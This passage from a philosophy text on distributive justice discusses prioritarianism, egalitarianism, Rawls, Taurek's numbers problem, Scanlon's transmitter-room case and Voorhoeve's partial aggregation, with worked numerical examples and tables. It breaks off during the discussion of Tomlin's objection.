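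Prioritarians think benefits to Bob matter more because his life is going badly, whether or not anyone else's is going well. They do not object to inequality as such. Parfit compares the badly off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out an argument for priority by the legal scholar Matthew Adler. Suppose we can move 3 units from Ann, who has 10, to Bob, who has 2. Ann has a claim against the transfer and Bob has a claim in favour of it, and each has 3 units at stake. If the strength of a claim depends at all on how well off the person is, Bob's claim must be stronger. A utilitarian will deny that it does and say that the two claims are equally strong.

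The argument from separability in the last section does not help the utilitarian here. It added up portions of fruit that were equally good to hand out, and a prioritarian can say that Bob's portion is a smaller benefit that matters more. According to the encyclopedia entry, a ranking must be prioritarian if it satisfies separability, the Pareto principle and anonymity, never jumps suddenly, and always counts transfers like the one from Ann to Bob as improvements.

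### Valuing equality

Parfit's egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Hardly anyone cares only about this, because then it would be just as good for everyone to be equally miserable as equally happy. Most egalitarians balance equality against the total. For two people, we might take their total utility and subtract half the gap between them. By this measure, (7, 7) is better than (16, 1), with 14 against 9.5, but (16, 4) is better than (5, 5), with 14 against 10.

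Subtracting half the gap is the same as counting the worse-off person's well-being one and a half times and the better-off person's half a time. Generalised Gini rules extend this to larger groups by ranking people from worst off to best off and giving each person a smaller weight than the one before.

These rules violate separability. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, raising Ann from 50 to 54 and lowering Bob from 100 to 90 is an improvement if Cat has 70 (392 against 390). It is not an improvement if Cat has 10 (228 against 230), because Cat is then the worst off and Ann's gain gets a weight of 2 instead of 3. An egalitarian could say that Cat's level should affect the comparison only if all three live in the same society. But Parfit finds it hard to see why inequality should be bad in itself only between people who have something to do with each other.

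Egalitarians and prioritarians can also agree on every ranking. With square roots, (16, 1) is exactly as good as giving Ann and Bob 6.25 each. That would be a total of 12.5 instead of 17, so we can count the difference of 4.5 as the loss from inequality. The same calculation gives a loss of 2 for (16, 4). We can therefore describe the square-root rule as ranking outcomes by their total minus the loss from inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every prioritarian ranking can be rewritten in this way, with some measure of inequality. In such cases, the two views differ in their reasons for the ranking.

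Parfit's levelling-down objection targets the egalitarian claim that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose half of a population is blind, and a disaster blinds the other half. The disaster removes the inequality, so the egalitarian must say it has made things better in one way, although it has helped nobody. Many people find this conclusion absurd. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see nothing good in the sighted people's loss.

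Most egalitarians reply that the disaster makes things worse overall. The rule that subtracts half the gap gives the same result, because taking a unit from the better-off person lowers the total by 1 and the amount subtracted by only a half. But Parfit (2012) argues that we should reject a theory that is wrong about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right.

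Other egalitarians accept the conclusion. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin agrees that a world where only some are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he adds that "equality is not all that matters" and thinks that egalitarians can resist the objection. He also attacks its assumption that nothing can be bad in any way unless it is bad for someone. Anyone who thinks it would be bad if the worst mass murderers had better lives than saints, even if this were bad for none of them, already believes that a pattern can be bad without harming anybody. Parfit thought that the levelling-down objection had great force but was not decisive.

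### Rawls and the original position

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, gives the worst off much stronger protection. He asks what principles people would choose for their society from what he calls the original position. In this imagined situation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, free and equal people reach an agreement behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides all their personal characteristics, so they don't know whether they are rich or poor, talented or not.

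Rawls thought that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities. They would then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged group as much as possible. He called this limit on inequality the difference principle. It resembles maximin, the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst possible result is best.

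Leximin ranks outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person. If the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally well off, we compare the second worst off, and so on. Rawls stated a version of leximin for social groups, but thought that real societies would hardly ever need the tie-breaks.

Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, would choose the society with the highest average utility. The observer would therefore choose (16, 1), which averages 8.5, over (7, 7), which averages 7. Rawls gave several reasons why people behind his veil of ignorance would not reason like this.

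- They have no evidence about their chances, and Rawls thought that people should not rest such an important choice on probabilities that come only from ignorance. They also have to justify the choice to their descendants.
- They can be sure of a decent minimum under Rawls's principles and may care little about getting more than that.
- The alternatives might turn out to be intolerable. If serfdom for a few raised the average, the average principle would recommend it, and they might be the serfs.
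- The average mixes different people's values. Ann's utility reflects her aims and Bob's reflects his, so no single set of aims lies behind the number that the observer maximises.

Rawls did not think maximin was a good rule in general. Suppose one option gives either 0 or 1,000 and another gives either 0.001 or 1. Under maximin, the second is better, but Rawls agreed that as such examples become more extreme, it becomes irrational at some point to follow the rule. He thought it fitted the original position because people there know so little and have so much to lose.

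Rawls's point about evidence is weaker than it looks, because Harsanyi's equal chances are a way of making the observer impartial, not an estimate, so we can stipulate them. The risk of serfdom is a better reason for caution, but the observer's utilities may already reflect it. Rawls conceded that if people are very averse to risk and their utilities reflect this, the average principle could come very close to his own.

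The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the equal chances but gives extra weight to bad possibilities. A cautious person might treat a half chance of being the better-off person as if it were only a quarter. They would then value (16, 1) at 1 + ¼ × 15 = 4.75 and prefer (7, 7), but they would value (16, 4) at 7 and prefer it to (5, 5). In a two-person society, this gives the same ranking as subtracting half the gap from the total. Buchak's version of the veil of ignorance therefore leads to a generalised Gini rule, while Harsanyi's leads to average utility and Rawls's to priority for the worst-off group.

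### Absolute priority

The table shows how the rules score the two choices, with the winner of each in bold.

| | (16, 1) | (7, 7) | (16, 4) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **17** | 14 | **20** | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 5 | **5.3** | **6** | 4.5 |
| Sum minus half the gap | 9.5 | **14** | **14** | 10 |
| Leximin (worst-off person) | 1 | **7** | 4 | **5** |

Leximin is the only rule that ranks (5, 5) above (16, 4). It would still do so if we replaced 16 with a billion, or 4 with 4.99. But if Bob had 5, the ranking would reverse, because the worst-off person would have 5 either way and Ann's gain would decide.

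The encyclopedia entry on prioritarianism gives a more concrete case. Everyone in a group has a serious chronic illness, and one of them, Darsh, also gets occasional tension headaches. We can use a pill either to stop Darsh's headaches getting slightly worse or to cure all the others of the illness. Under leximin, we should treat the headaches, even if the pill could cure thousands of others.

Rawls considered a similar objection, that it seems extraordinary that whether the better off may gain a billion dollars should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replied that his principle applies to a society's basic institutions, not to such abstract choices. In a society with equal liberties and open opportunities, he argued, large gains at the top would nearly always come with some way of helping people at the bottom. This may be enough to defend the difference principle, but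 it does not defend using leximin to rank outcomes in general, since doctors can face choices like the one about the pill.

### Should a unit of well-being count for less?

Utilitarians also object to milder forms of priority. They already accept that £100 does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Prioritarians go further and say that even when the benefits are equally large, the poor person's matters more. Utilitarians reply that a unit of benefit is, by definition, as good for a rich person as for a poor one, so they see no reason to count it for less when it goes to the rich person.

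Prioritarians answer that how much something benefits a person is a separate question from how much it matters that they get it. Adler's argument about claims depends on this distinction. Utilitarians may suspect that prioritarians have not really imagined equal benefits. We are used to money doing less for people who have more of it, but we have little experience of units of well-being. When we hear that Ann goes from 99 to 100 in well-being and Bob from 9 to 10, we may picture Ann getting a slightly better car and Bob getting enough to eat.

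To settle this we would need a measure of benefits that doesn't depend on how much we think they matter. One common choice is to count a year of very happy life as one unit. Priority still seems attractive on that measure. If we can give one more happy year either to Ann, who will otherwise live to 90, or to Bob, who will otherwise die at 20, most of us would give it to Bob, whereas a utilitarian would be indifferent.

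### The calibration argument

Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, raise a different problem for prioritarians. Suppose Ann and Bob could both have 50 happy years, or Ann could have 49.1 and Bob 51. The unequal outcome has a slightly higher total, but it seems reasonable to prefer the equal one. Suppose also that, at every level of well-being, we would reject a loss of 0.9 for one person and a gain of 1 for the other. Nebel and Stefánsson prove that prioritarians with this preference must also reject a loss of 8 for Ann, no matter how much Bob gains.

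They adapted this result from one that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 about people who turn down small gambles. The proof is easiest to follow if we start with a stronger preference and suppose that, whenever two people are equally well off, we would refuse to take half a unit from one to give a whole unit to the other.

1. Start with both people at 100. Since we refuse the trade, the step from 100 to 101 must count for less than the step from 99.5 to 100.
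2. Now start with both at 101. The step from 101 to 102 must count for less than the step from 100.5 to 101. That is the upper half of the step from 100 to 101, and for a prioritarian the upper half can't count for more than the lower half. So the step from 101 to 102 counts for less than half as much as the step from 100 to 101.
3. By the same reasoning, each further unit counts for less than half as much as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, all the units above 100 together count for less than twice the step from 100 to 101.
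4. By step 1, they also count for less than twice the step from 99.5 to 100, and therefore for less than the whole unit from 99 to 100.

So we must prefer that Ann and Bob both have 100 than that Ann has 99 and Bob has a billion.

Prioritarians gain less than we might expect by caring about small inequalities only when people are not already doing very well. Suppose we refuse to trade a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1, but only up to level 100. We must then prefer everyone having 75 to half the people having 55 and the other half having 1.67 million.

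We might also doubt our intuitions about numbers like these, since the size of a unit is arbitrary. Nebel and Stefánsson answer with a version that uses percentages. Many prioritarians, including those who use square roots, think that multiplying everybody's well-being by the same number never changes the ranking. If they refuse, at even one level of well-being, to make Ann 0.5% worse off to make Bob 1% better off, they must also refuse to make Ann 2% worse off, however large the gain to Bob.

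Generalised Gini rules avoid the original problem, but they can have extreme consequences when there are many people. With two people, refusing to take half a unit from the worse off to give a whole unit to the better off only requires giving the worse-off person more than twice the weight. Now suppose there are 10,000 people, and for each pair of neighbours in the ranking we would refuse to take 0.9 units from the worse off to give 1 to the better off. Each person then has less than nine tenths of the weight of the person just below, and over thousands of ranks the weights shrink to almost nothing. As a result, we must prefer everyone being equally well off to half of them losing 2 units and the other half gaining 10²²⁹ each.

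Nebel and Stefánsson see some indirect support for the plain sum in these results, although they would prefer to find a new theory that avoids both extremes. Their argument is also a problem for utilitarians who explain our dislike of inequality by the diminishing value of money. Suppose that, solely because money has diminishing value, we would refuse to take $500 from one person to give $1,000 to another with the same wealth, whenever that wealth is at most $100,000. Then we must prefer both people having $75,000 to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion.

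A prioritarian's easiest reply is to stop refusing such small trades at every level of well-being. The square-root rule prefers the equal outcome over a loss of 0.9 for one person and a gain of 1 for the other only if the two people have less than about 4.5 units each. At 50 units each it accepts the trade, so it avoids the extreme consequences of always refusing. Nebel and Stefánsson think this makes priority less attractive, because giving up a tenth of a unit in total to protect the worse off seemed so reasonable. But a prioritarian need not protect people with 50 happy years as strongly as people with 4, and can treat the argument as a limit on how much priority to give.

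### Many small gains

Priority also does not stop small gains from adding up. Suppose everyone has 100 units, and reducing one person to 0 would give everyone else 1 more. The plain sum rises if more than 100 people gain. If we add up square roots instead, the victim's loss counts for 10 and each gain for about 0.05, so the total rises only if at least 201 people gain. The Gini rule that weights people by the odd numbers, with 1 for the best off, 3 for the next and so on, also requires at least 201. If each person gains only a hundredth of a unit, the square-root total still rises once about 20,000 people gain.

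Someone who thinks that adding up gains ignores the separateness of persons will therefore object to most of these rules as well as to the plain sum. Leximin rules out the trade however many people gain, but it would do so even if the one person lost only a thousandth of a unit.

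## The view that different people's losses do not add up

If we give priority to the worse off, it takes more small gains to outweigh one person's ruin, but enough small gains still will. Some philosophers object to adding up different people's gains at all, because nobody receives the total. They can grant that we can measure exactly how much well-being each person gains or loses.

### A total that nobody enjoys

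Suppose Ann can either lose 1 unit of well-being to a filling today or lose 3 units to toothache next month. She should have the filling, and next month she will be better off for it. Now suppose Ann's filling would somehow spare Bob a 3-unit toothache instead. The filling raises total well-being by 2 units in both cases, but in the second case nothing makes up for Ann's pain, because Bob gets the benefit.

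Rawls thought that utilitarians miss this difference because they take a way of choosing that suits one person and apply it to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own and arranges them into a single system. The spectator then decides much as a business owner does when looking for the most profitable use of a budget. Rawls concluded that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

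This explains why adding up can seem more obviously right than it is, but it doesn't show that adding up is wrong. Rawls said only that we should not expect the right principle for many people with separate aims to match the right principle for one. There are also arguments for adding that don't merge people's desires. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, starts from what is good for each person separately.

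Nozick wrote more bluntly that there is "no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice" (quoted in Essential Scholars 2022, an introduction to his work). There are only individual people, and if we use one of them for the sake of others, we benefit only the others. Nozick was defending people's rights, so his point applies most directly to taking something from Ann to give it to Bob, and less directly to a council choosing between a garden and a skate park, which isn't using anyone.

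Nagel (1981), in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, replied that utilitarians don't need "the silly idea of a social entity". They need only believe, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one, and worse for ten to suffer a harm than for one. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that summing requires a single being who feels the total, but not to someone who rejects the belief itself.

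### Taurek's drug

The philosopher John Taurek rejected it. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took up a case from Philippa Foot in which six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people think that we ought to save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek argued that we have no such duty, in three steps:

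1. Suppose the drug belongs to David. He does nothing wrong if he takes it himself. The five may tell him that their deaths would be a worse thing than his, but he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of them stands to lose a life, and so does he.
2. If David may choose the outcome that is best for him, then another owner of the drug, who has made no promises to anyone, may choose that outcome for his sake. Perhaps David is a friend.
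3. A real duty to save five lives would not vanish just because the owner likes David. If the five had a contract for the drug, for example, liking David would be no excuse for breaking it. So the owner had no duty to the five in the first place, and neither does an owner who knows none of the six.

Taurek's other argument is about what we value when we save people. If a fire threatens six equally precious objects and we can reach either five of them or one, we should rescue the five, because together they are worth five times as much to us. But a person's arm, unlike a statue's, matters to us because the person will miss it. If five people die, none of them loses more than David would, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great.

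If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of them an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty. As Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One*, Taurek says only what he himself would do, though some readers take him to mean that we must toss a coin. On Muñoz's reading, we may save either the one or the five, but we may not let anyone die needlessly, so we can't treat just one of the five and throw away the rest of the drug.

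### Whose permission is it?

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, objected to the second of Taurek's three steps. He asked which of these claims we should give up, since they can't all be true:

- If it would cost us nothing to save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, we ought to save the life.
- We need not give up our own arm to save a stranger's life.
- Whether we ought to save the stranger's life can't depend on whether the arm is ours or somebody else's.

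Taurek gives up the first claim. He says it would not be wrong to spare one stranger the loss of an arm and let another die, since the one who would lose the arm could permissibly make that choice himself. Parfit gives up the third claim. Most of us think we may give some priority to our own welfare, but this doesn't permit us to protect whomever we like at a stranger's expense. So although David may keep his drug, it doesn't follow that we may give him ours. Perhaps we may save a friend instead of five strangers, because losing someone we love would be terrible for us. But if David is only an acquaintance we happen to prefer, few people would think it right to let the five die.

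Taurek also considered a coast guard captain who can evacuate either a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people in the south. It seems absurd for the captain to toss a coin. Taurek granted that the captain may have a duty to sail north, but he thought this duty would come from an agreement among the people who paid for the ship.

Suppose one of six islanders will be stranded alone in the south when a volcano erupts, and nobody knows which one. If the captain always sails to the larger group, each islander has a five in six chance of rescue. If the captain tosses a coin, each has a one in two chance. Saving the larger group is, in Harsanyi's terms, the better prospect for everyone, so they should all vote for it, and nobody has to claim that five deaths are worse than one. But if one islander already lives in the south, the policy gives that person no chance. Taurek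 thought it would then be unfair to ask this islander to pay an equal share for the ship.

Parfit agreed that it would be unfair to make David help pay for a service that would never rescue him, but denied that a coin toss is the remedy. Suppose the captain could save either five lives or David's umbrella. It would be just as unfair to make David help pay for a service that would never rescue his umbrella, but nobody would toss a coin between the umbrella and the five lives. The five should pay David's share instead.

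### Fifty headaches

Taurek wrote that he could not understand what the sum of different people's pains was supposed to be. If many people have a mild headache, nobody has a migraine as a result. Parfit replied that those who add up pains agree with this, but think that many small pains can together be as bad as one great pain.

We already add up suffering within one life. Ann might decide that fifty mild headaches would be worse than a migraine, meaning that she would suffer more in total, although she would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people have one headache each, each as bad as one of Ann's, there is about as much suffering as if Ann had all fifty. C. S. Lewis denied this, arguing that nobody suffers the total. Parfit asked why we should not also require that somebody suffer it at a single moment. If we did, an hour of agony would contain no more suffering than a second of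 it.

So there can be more suffering when more people suffer, but Taurek may have meant that different people's suffering doesn't combine to make an outcome worse. Then a disaster that hurts a million people is no worse than an accident that hurts one of them just as badly, which is very hard to believe. At times Taurek refuses to call any outcome simply worse, only worse for somebody. Parfit replies that we would then need some other reason to prevent even an outcome that is worse for everyone.

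Fifty people's headaches still differ from Ann's fifty in who suffers them. If Ann has all the headaches in place of a migraine, she is the one who both avoids the migraine and suffers the headaches, whereas if fifty other people have them, she suffers nothing. We can agree with Parfit about the amount of suffering and still doubt that the amount should determine what we do.

### Comparing claims one person at a time

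T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory around the doubt that different people's losses add up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In his theory, only individuals can reject a principle, and only for reasons that concern individuals, so the viewers of a television programme can't combine their separate annoyances into one large objection.

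In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will end in an hour, and his injuries will not get worse if we wait. Scanlon thought we should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

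Suppose that another hour of shocks would lower Jones's well-being by 1,000 units, and that the interruption would lower each viewer's by 1. A utilitarian should leave him there if more than 1,000 people are watching. A prioritarian who uses square roots would require a larger audience, but would also leave him there if it were large enough. If we instead compare Jones with one viewer at a time, his loss is always 1,000 and the viewer's is always 1, however many people are watching.

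This method is called pairwise comparison. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes it as choosing the option that makes the largest loss to any one person as small as possible. It is based on what each person stands to lose, whereas leximin is based on how badly off people end up. Under leximin, Darsh got the pill for his headaches, but under pairwise comparison we should cure the others of their illness, because each of them stands to lose far more than he does.

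Taurek also thought it natural to compare losses one person at a time, but he would allow us to prevent a smaller loss instead of the largest, as his case of the arm and the life shows.

Years before Scanlon's book, Parfit asked what could justify a rule like this. We might want to free Jones because he would otherwise be the worst-off person. To test this explanation, Parfit imagined many people who were in agony yesterday and one person, Z, who had only a minor pain. Today we can spare either Z a day of agony or each of the others a day of minor pain. Suppose a day of agony counts for 50 and a day of minor pain for 1.

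| | Z's pain over both days | Pain of each of the others over both days |
|---|---|---|
| We help Z today | 1 | 51 |
| We help the others today | 51 | 50 |

Z has 50 at stake and each of the others has 1, so under pairwise comparison we should help Z. But somebody ends up with 51 whatever we do, so we can't justify this by appealing to the worst off. Nor can we appeal to the amount of pain, since a thousand minor pains come to more than one day of agony. Parfit saw two remaining explanations. One is Taurek's view that pains in different lives never combine to make an outcome worse. The other is that the urgency of people's claims doesn't always match the badness of outcomes, so we should sometimes prevent one great harm even though the smaller harms are worse in total. Scanlon's view fits the second, which lets him say that it is worse if more people suffer.

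### Breaking the tie

Scanlon did not want to toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. But if we compare David with each of the five in turn, the losses are equal every time. So he and the philosopher Frances Kamm used the balancing argument to make the extra lives matter without adding them up.

Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, gives an example with starving castaways. Al is on one island, Bob and Cait are on another, and our lifeboat can reach only one island in time. Al's claim balances Bob's, so if they were the only castaways, we could go to either island. But Cait is with Bob, and nobody is left to balance her claim. We should therefore go to her island, where we can save Bob as well. Kamm argued that if we made the same decision whether or not Cait was there, we would be treating her as if she did not matter.

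The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that the balancing argument adds claims after all. If we take the claims one at a time, Al ties with Bob and with Cait, and neither comparison favours the second island. Cait's claim breaks the tie only because we weigh it together with Bob's. Henning finds this convincing, and reports that Kamm has accepted that the balancing argument is open to the objection.

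Muñoz instead treats the castaways as voters. Parfit ended his reply to Taurek with "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz thinks that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Under majority rule each voter counts for one, since it makes no difference who casts which vote. But the same is true under a unanimity rule, where one opponent can block any majority. Taurek's view resembles a unanimity rule, because one person on the other island is enough to free us from any duty to sail to the larger group.

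The balancing argument therefore needs a further condition, which Muñoz calls responsiveness: if two options are tied, one person changing sides breaks the tie. Taurek can reject this condition. If David is in the north and fifty-one people are in the south, Taurek sees a tie, and he would still see one if somebody moved north. He can still give weight to each person. If everyone were in the south, we would have to go there, but we would not if one person were in the north. Muñoz mentions that a two-thirds majority rule also treats voters alike without being responsive. With three votes against two, neither side wins, and if one of the three changes sides, there is still no winner.

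Kamm has another argument that uses no sums. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, by the Pareto principle. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al, by anonymity. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Al. We ranked some of Ann's and Bob's outcomes in the same way.

To resist this argument, Taurek has to give up anonymity as a principle about outcomes. Muñoz suggests that he could call the deaths of Al and Bob "on a par", meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways, like two jobs that are hard to compare. A small improvement to one of two exactly equal things makes it better than the other, but it may not if the two are only on a par. So saving Bob and Cait could be better than saving Bob alone without being better than saving Al.

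Still, saving an extra life is not a small improvement. Muñoz accepts that a large enough difference can decide between options that are on a par, since we should save one person's life before saving a finger of either of two others. He finds Taurek's view almost incredible, but suspects that nobody can refute it from premises Taurek would feel any pressure to accept.

### Making numbers matter without a sum

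Henning thinks that if a lifeboat can reach only one of two islands, we should save the larger group because that is what the castaways themselves would decide. People whose lives are at stake have a claim to be helped and a claim to a say in the decision. We can give them an equal say by giving everyone one vote. If each castaway votes for their own island, the boat goes to the larger group. If the majority asks us to toss a coin, we should toss it, even if we think this is a mistake. If we can't contact the castaways, we should act on our best guess about how they would vote.

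Henning denies that this amounts to adding up losses, because our duty is to follow the vote, not to satisfy as many people as possible. If we ignored the radio and sailed to the larger group without asking, we would violate every castaway's right to decide just as much as if we had sailed to the smaller group.

But Henning still has to explain why the majority should win, and for this he relies on a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a verdict, favours no voter and no option, and is responsive. Muñoz objects that Henning merely finds responsiveness plausible, which is not an argument against Taurek. Al, who will die if the vote goes ahead, may well prefer a rule that gives him a veto.

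We could also draw one of the votes at random and follow it. Al would then have a one in three chance of rescue, and Bob and Cait would have two in three. Henning replies that if chances matter this much, people should be able to vote on the chances themselves, and then one person can manipulate the result. Suppose eight people vote for a 90% chance of sailing north. The ninth wants 80% but votes for 0%. Drawing one of the nine votes at random then gives an overall chance of sailing north of (8 × 90%) ÷ 9, which is 80%.

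Henning traces the idea of drawing a vote to Saunders's *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (2009), among others. Saunders argues that critics have not shown lotteries weighted by group size to be unfair. In Taurek's case, David would have a one in six chance and the five would have five in six. On average this saves about 4.3 lives, compared with 3 for a coin toss and 5 for always saving the larger group. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe these lotteries as sensitive to the numbers without always favouring the larger group. Such a lottery always gives David some chance, but one time in six he is saved and the five die.

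Nien-Hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman appeal to equal shares instead. An officer has one soldier under fire at one outpost and five at another, and can send armour to only one outpost. They argue that ideally all six would get armour, so the officer should come as close to that as possible by sending it to the five. Muñoz answers that it depends on how we measure closeness. If we count the soldiers without armour, sending it to the five comes closer, because it leaves one soldier without armour rather than five. But if we look only at how far the soldier who gets least falls short, the two options are equally close, since somebody has no armour either way.

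Henning can also explain why we should free Jones. He would weight votes by what people have at stake and give none to those with very little to lose by comparison, so the football fans would not get a vote. This resembles the view that smaller losses can together outweigh a greater one only if they are serious enough compared with it.

### Valuing each person separately

Taurek's comparison with objects suggests another complaint about the sum, that utilitarians treat people as containers for well-being and don't mind which container it is in. Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that utilitarians can instead care about Ann's well-being for her sake and Bob's for his, as two separate things that matter. The total is then only a way of weighing these concerns against each other.

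We regret losing people differently from losing money. If we can save only one of two £20 notes from a fire, we have no reason to mind which one burns. If we can save only one of two children, we lose something that the other child does not replace, even if saving either would have been equally good. Utilitarians can feel this regret as strongly as anyone else.

This does not change what a utilitarian does. David still dies, and neither he nor Ann is compensated. But a utilitarian can admit that nothing makes up for Ann's loss when the council builds the skate park and still say that Bob's larger gain outweighs it, since a gain can outweigh a loss without making up for it. And if Ann's uncompensated loss ruled out the skate park, Bob's uncompensated loss would rule out the garden too.

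## The view that only sufficiently serious losses add up

If we compare Jones with one television viewer at a time, we free him however many people are watching. But suppose a health service can save either one young adult from dying of appendicitis or a million from paraplegia. None of the million would lose as much as the one who would die, so under pairwise comparison the service should save the one. Many people who want to free Jones reject that conclusion.

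Partial aggregation is the view that smaller losses can together outweigh a greater one only if each is serious enough compared with it. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches can.

| | Can enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death? | Can enough headaches? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum, with or without priority for the worse off | Yes | Yes |
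| Leximin and pairwise comparison | No | No |
| Partial aggregation | Yes | No |

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The best-known version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* The principle, called Aggregate Relevant Claims, has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim on us to be helped.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy all of them.
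3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from our help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each at its strength.

The third clause gives some priority to the worse off, but the worst-off person does not always have the strongest claim. A large gain for someone doing fairly well can matter more than a tiny gain for someone doing badly, so we would not give Darsh the pill for his headaches.

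The fourth clause is a filter, and it looks at claims one at a time. Suppose a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against paraplegia 40 and a claim against a headache 0.01, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. Three people facing paraplegia then outweigh one facing death, by 120 to 100. A million headaches would add up to 10,000, but each of them falls far below 10, so we never get to add them. (The numbers are only for illustration. Voorhoeve's principle does not say what fraction is enough.)

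### What we may refuse to give up

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) tries to explain why the line should fall between paraplegia and headaches by appealing to what people may morally refuse to give up for a stranger.

Voorhoeve proposes that a claim is relevant exactly when the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, if the choice were theirs. Suppose Petra will soon become paraplegic, a stranger has a terminal illness, and Petra has just enough money to treat one of them. Nobody else can help. It would be admirable of her to save the stranger, but she may treat herself. If she were only about to get a headache, she would have to save the stranger.

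Voorhoeve thinks this matters to the rest of us because taking people's separateness seriously means imagining ourselves in each person's place in turn. If we do this with Petra's paraplegia and the stranger's illness, we find a conflict, since each of them may want to come first. With a headache and a death there is no conflict, because even the person with the headache, favouring themselves as much as morality allows, would have to let the dying person go first. Steuwer borrows this test in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* and adds that people with headaches can hardly complain if we do not help them, because they would not have been allowed to help themselves instead.

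On Voorhoeve's view, Petra's permission to favour herself only gets her claim counted, and after that we treat everyone impartially. He does not say that we may favour Petra because she may favour herself, so his view does not conflict with Parfit's denial that David's permission to keep his own drug passes to us.

Another problem is that the line now depends on how much we must sacrifice for strangers, which is itself controversial. Someone who thinks we need not give up a finger to save a stranger's life has to accept that enough lost fingers outweigh a death, while someone who thinks we must give up our legs has to accept that no number of people facing paraplegia outweighs one death. Both might have drawn the line elsewhere if they had been thinking about the health service.

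The philosopher John Halstead suspects that defenders of the principle have adjusted it until it gives the answers they want. Voorhoeve replies that we should look for principles that explain our firmest judgements and also fit with deeper ideals, such as sympathy with each person in turn. The reply seems fair, because the test about Petra does not involve the number of people on either side.

Alec Walen has suggested making the cutoff less abrupt. With a threshold of a tenth, eleven claims of strength 10 outweigh a death, but a billion claims of strength 9.9 count for nothing. On Walen's view, a claim's weight falls gradually to zero as the gap between the claim and its strongest competitor grows.

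Voorhoeve also discusses a practical application of the principle, a Dutch proposal for setting health priorities. Under this proposal, moderate and large burdens can together take priority over saving a life, and more severe burdens get some extra weight.

### Three options

Partial aggregation can produce a cycle when there are three options. In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann (2022) describes a choice between saving one person from death (A), 100 people from serious injury (B) or a million people from headaches (C). Headaches are relevant to serious injuries, and serious injuries to death, but headaches are not relevant to death, so A beats C. If the injuries together outweigh the death, and the headaches together outweigh the injuries, then B also beats A and C beats B.

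Voorhoeve's principle avoids the circle by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim in the whole choice. Because somebody might die, the headaches don't count, and we should choose B. But if A were not available, we should choose C. So an option we do not take changes which of the other two we should take. Defenders say that sparing people headaches instead of saving the dying person would disrespect that person, whereas sparing people serious injuries would not. An option not taken also affects the choice of Sen's dinner guest, who takes an apple only if another is left.

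Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with these circles fails. Mann keeps partial aggregation but thinks we should stop asking whether a headache is relevant to the choice as a whole, because curing it can be a reason to choose C instead of B without being a reason to choose C instead of A. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, defends this theory at length and extends it to choices that affect which people will exist.

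### Tomlin's problem

A worse difficulty arises with only two options. For simplicity, Voorhoeve considered only cases in which the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Real groups of patients are more mixed, even when they have the same condition. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) shows what can go wrong when we apply the principle to such groups.

Suppose that in Tomlin's case a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against a severe harm 10.5 and a claim against a mild harm 6. As before, a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Severe harms therefore count against death, and mild harms count against severe harms but not against death.

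| | Side A | Side B | Which side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death (100) | 10 severe harms (105) | B |
| Later | 1 death and 1 mild harm (106) | 10 severe harms (105) and a billion mild harms (ignored) | A |

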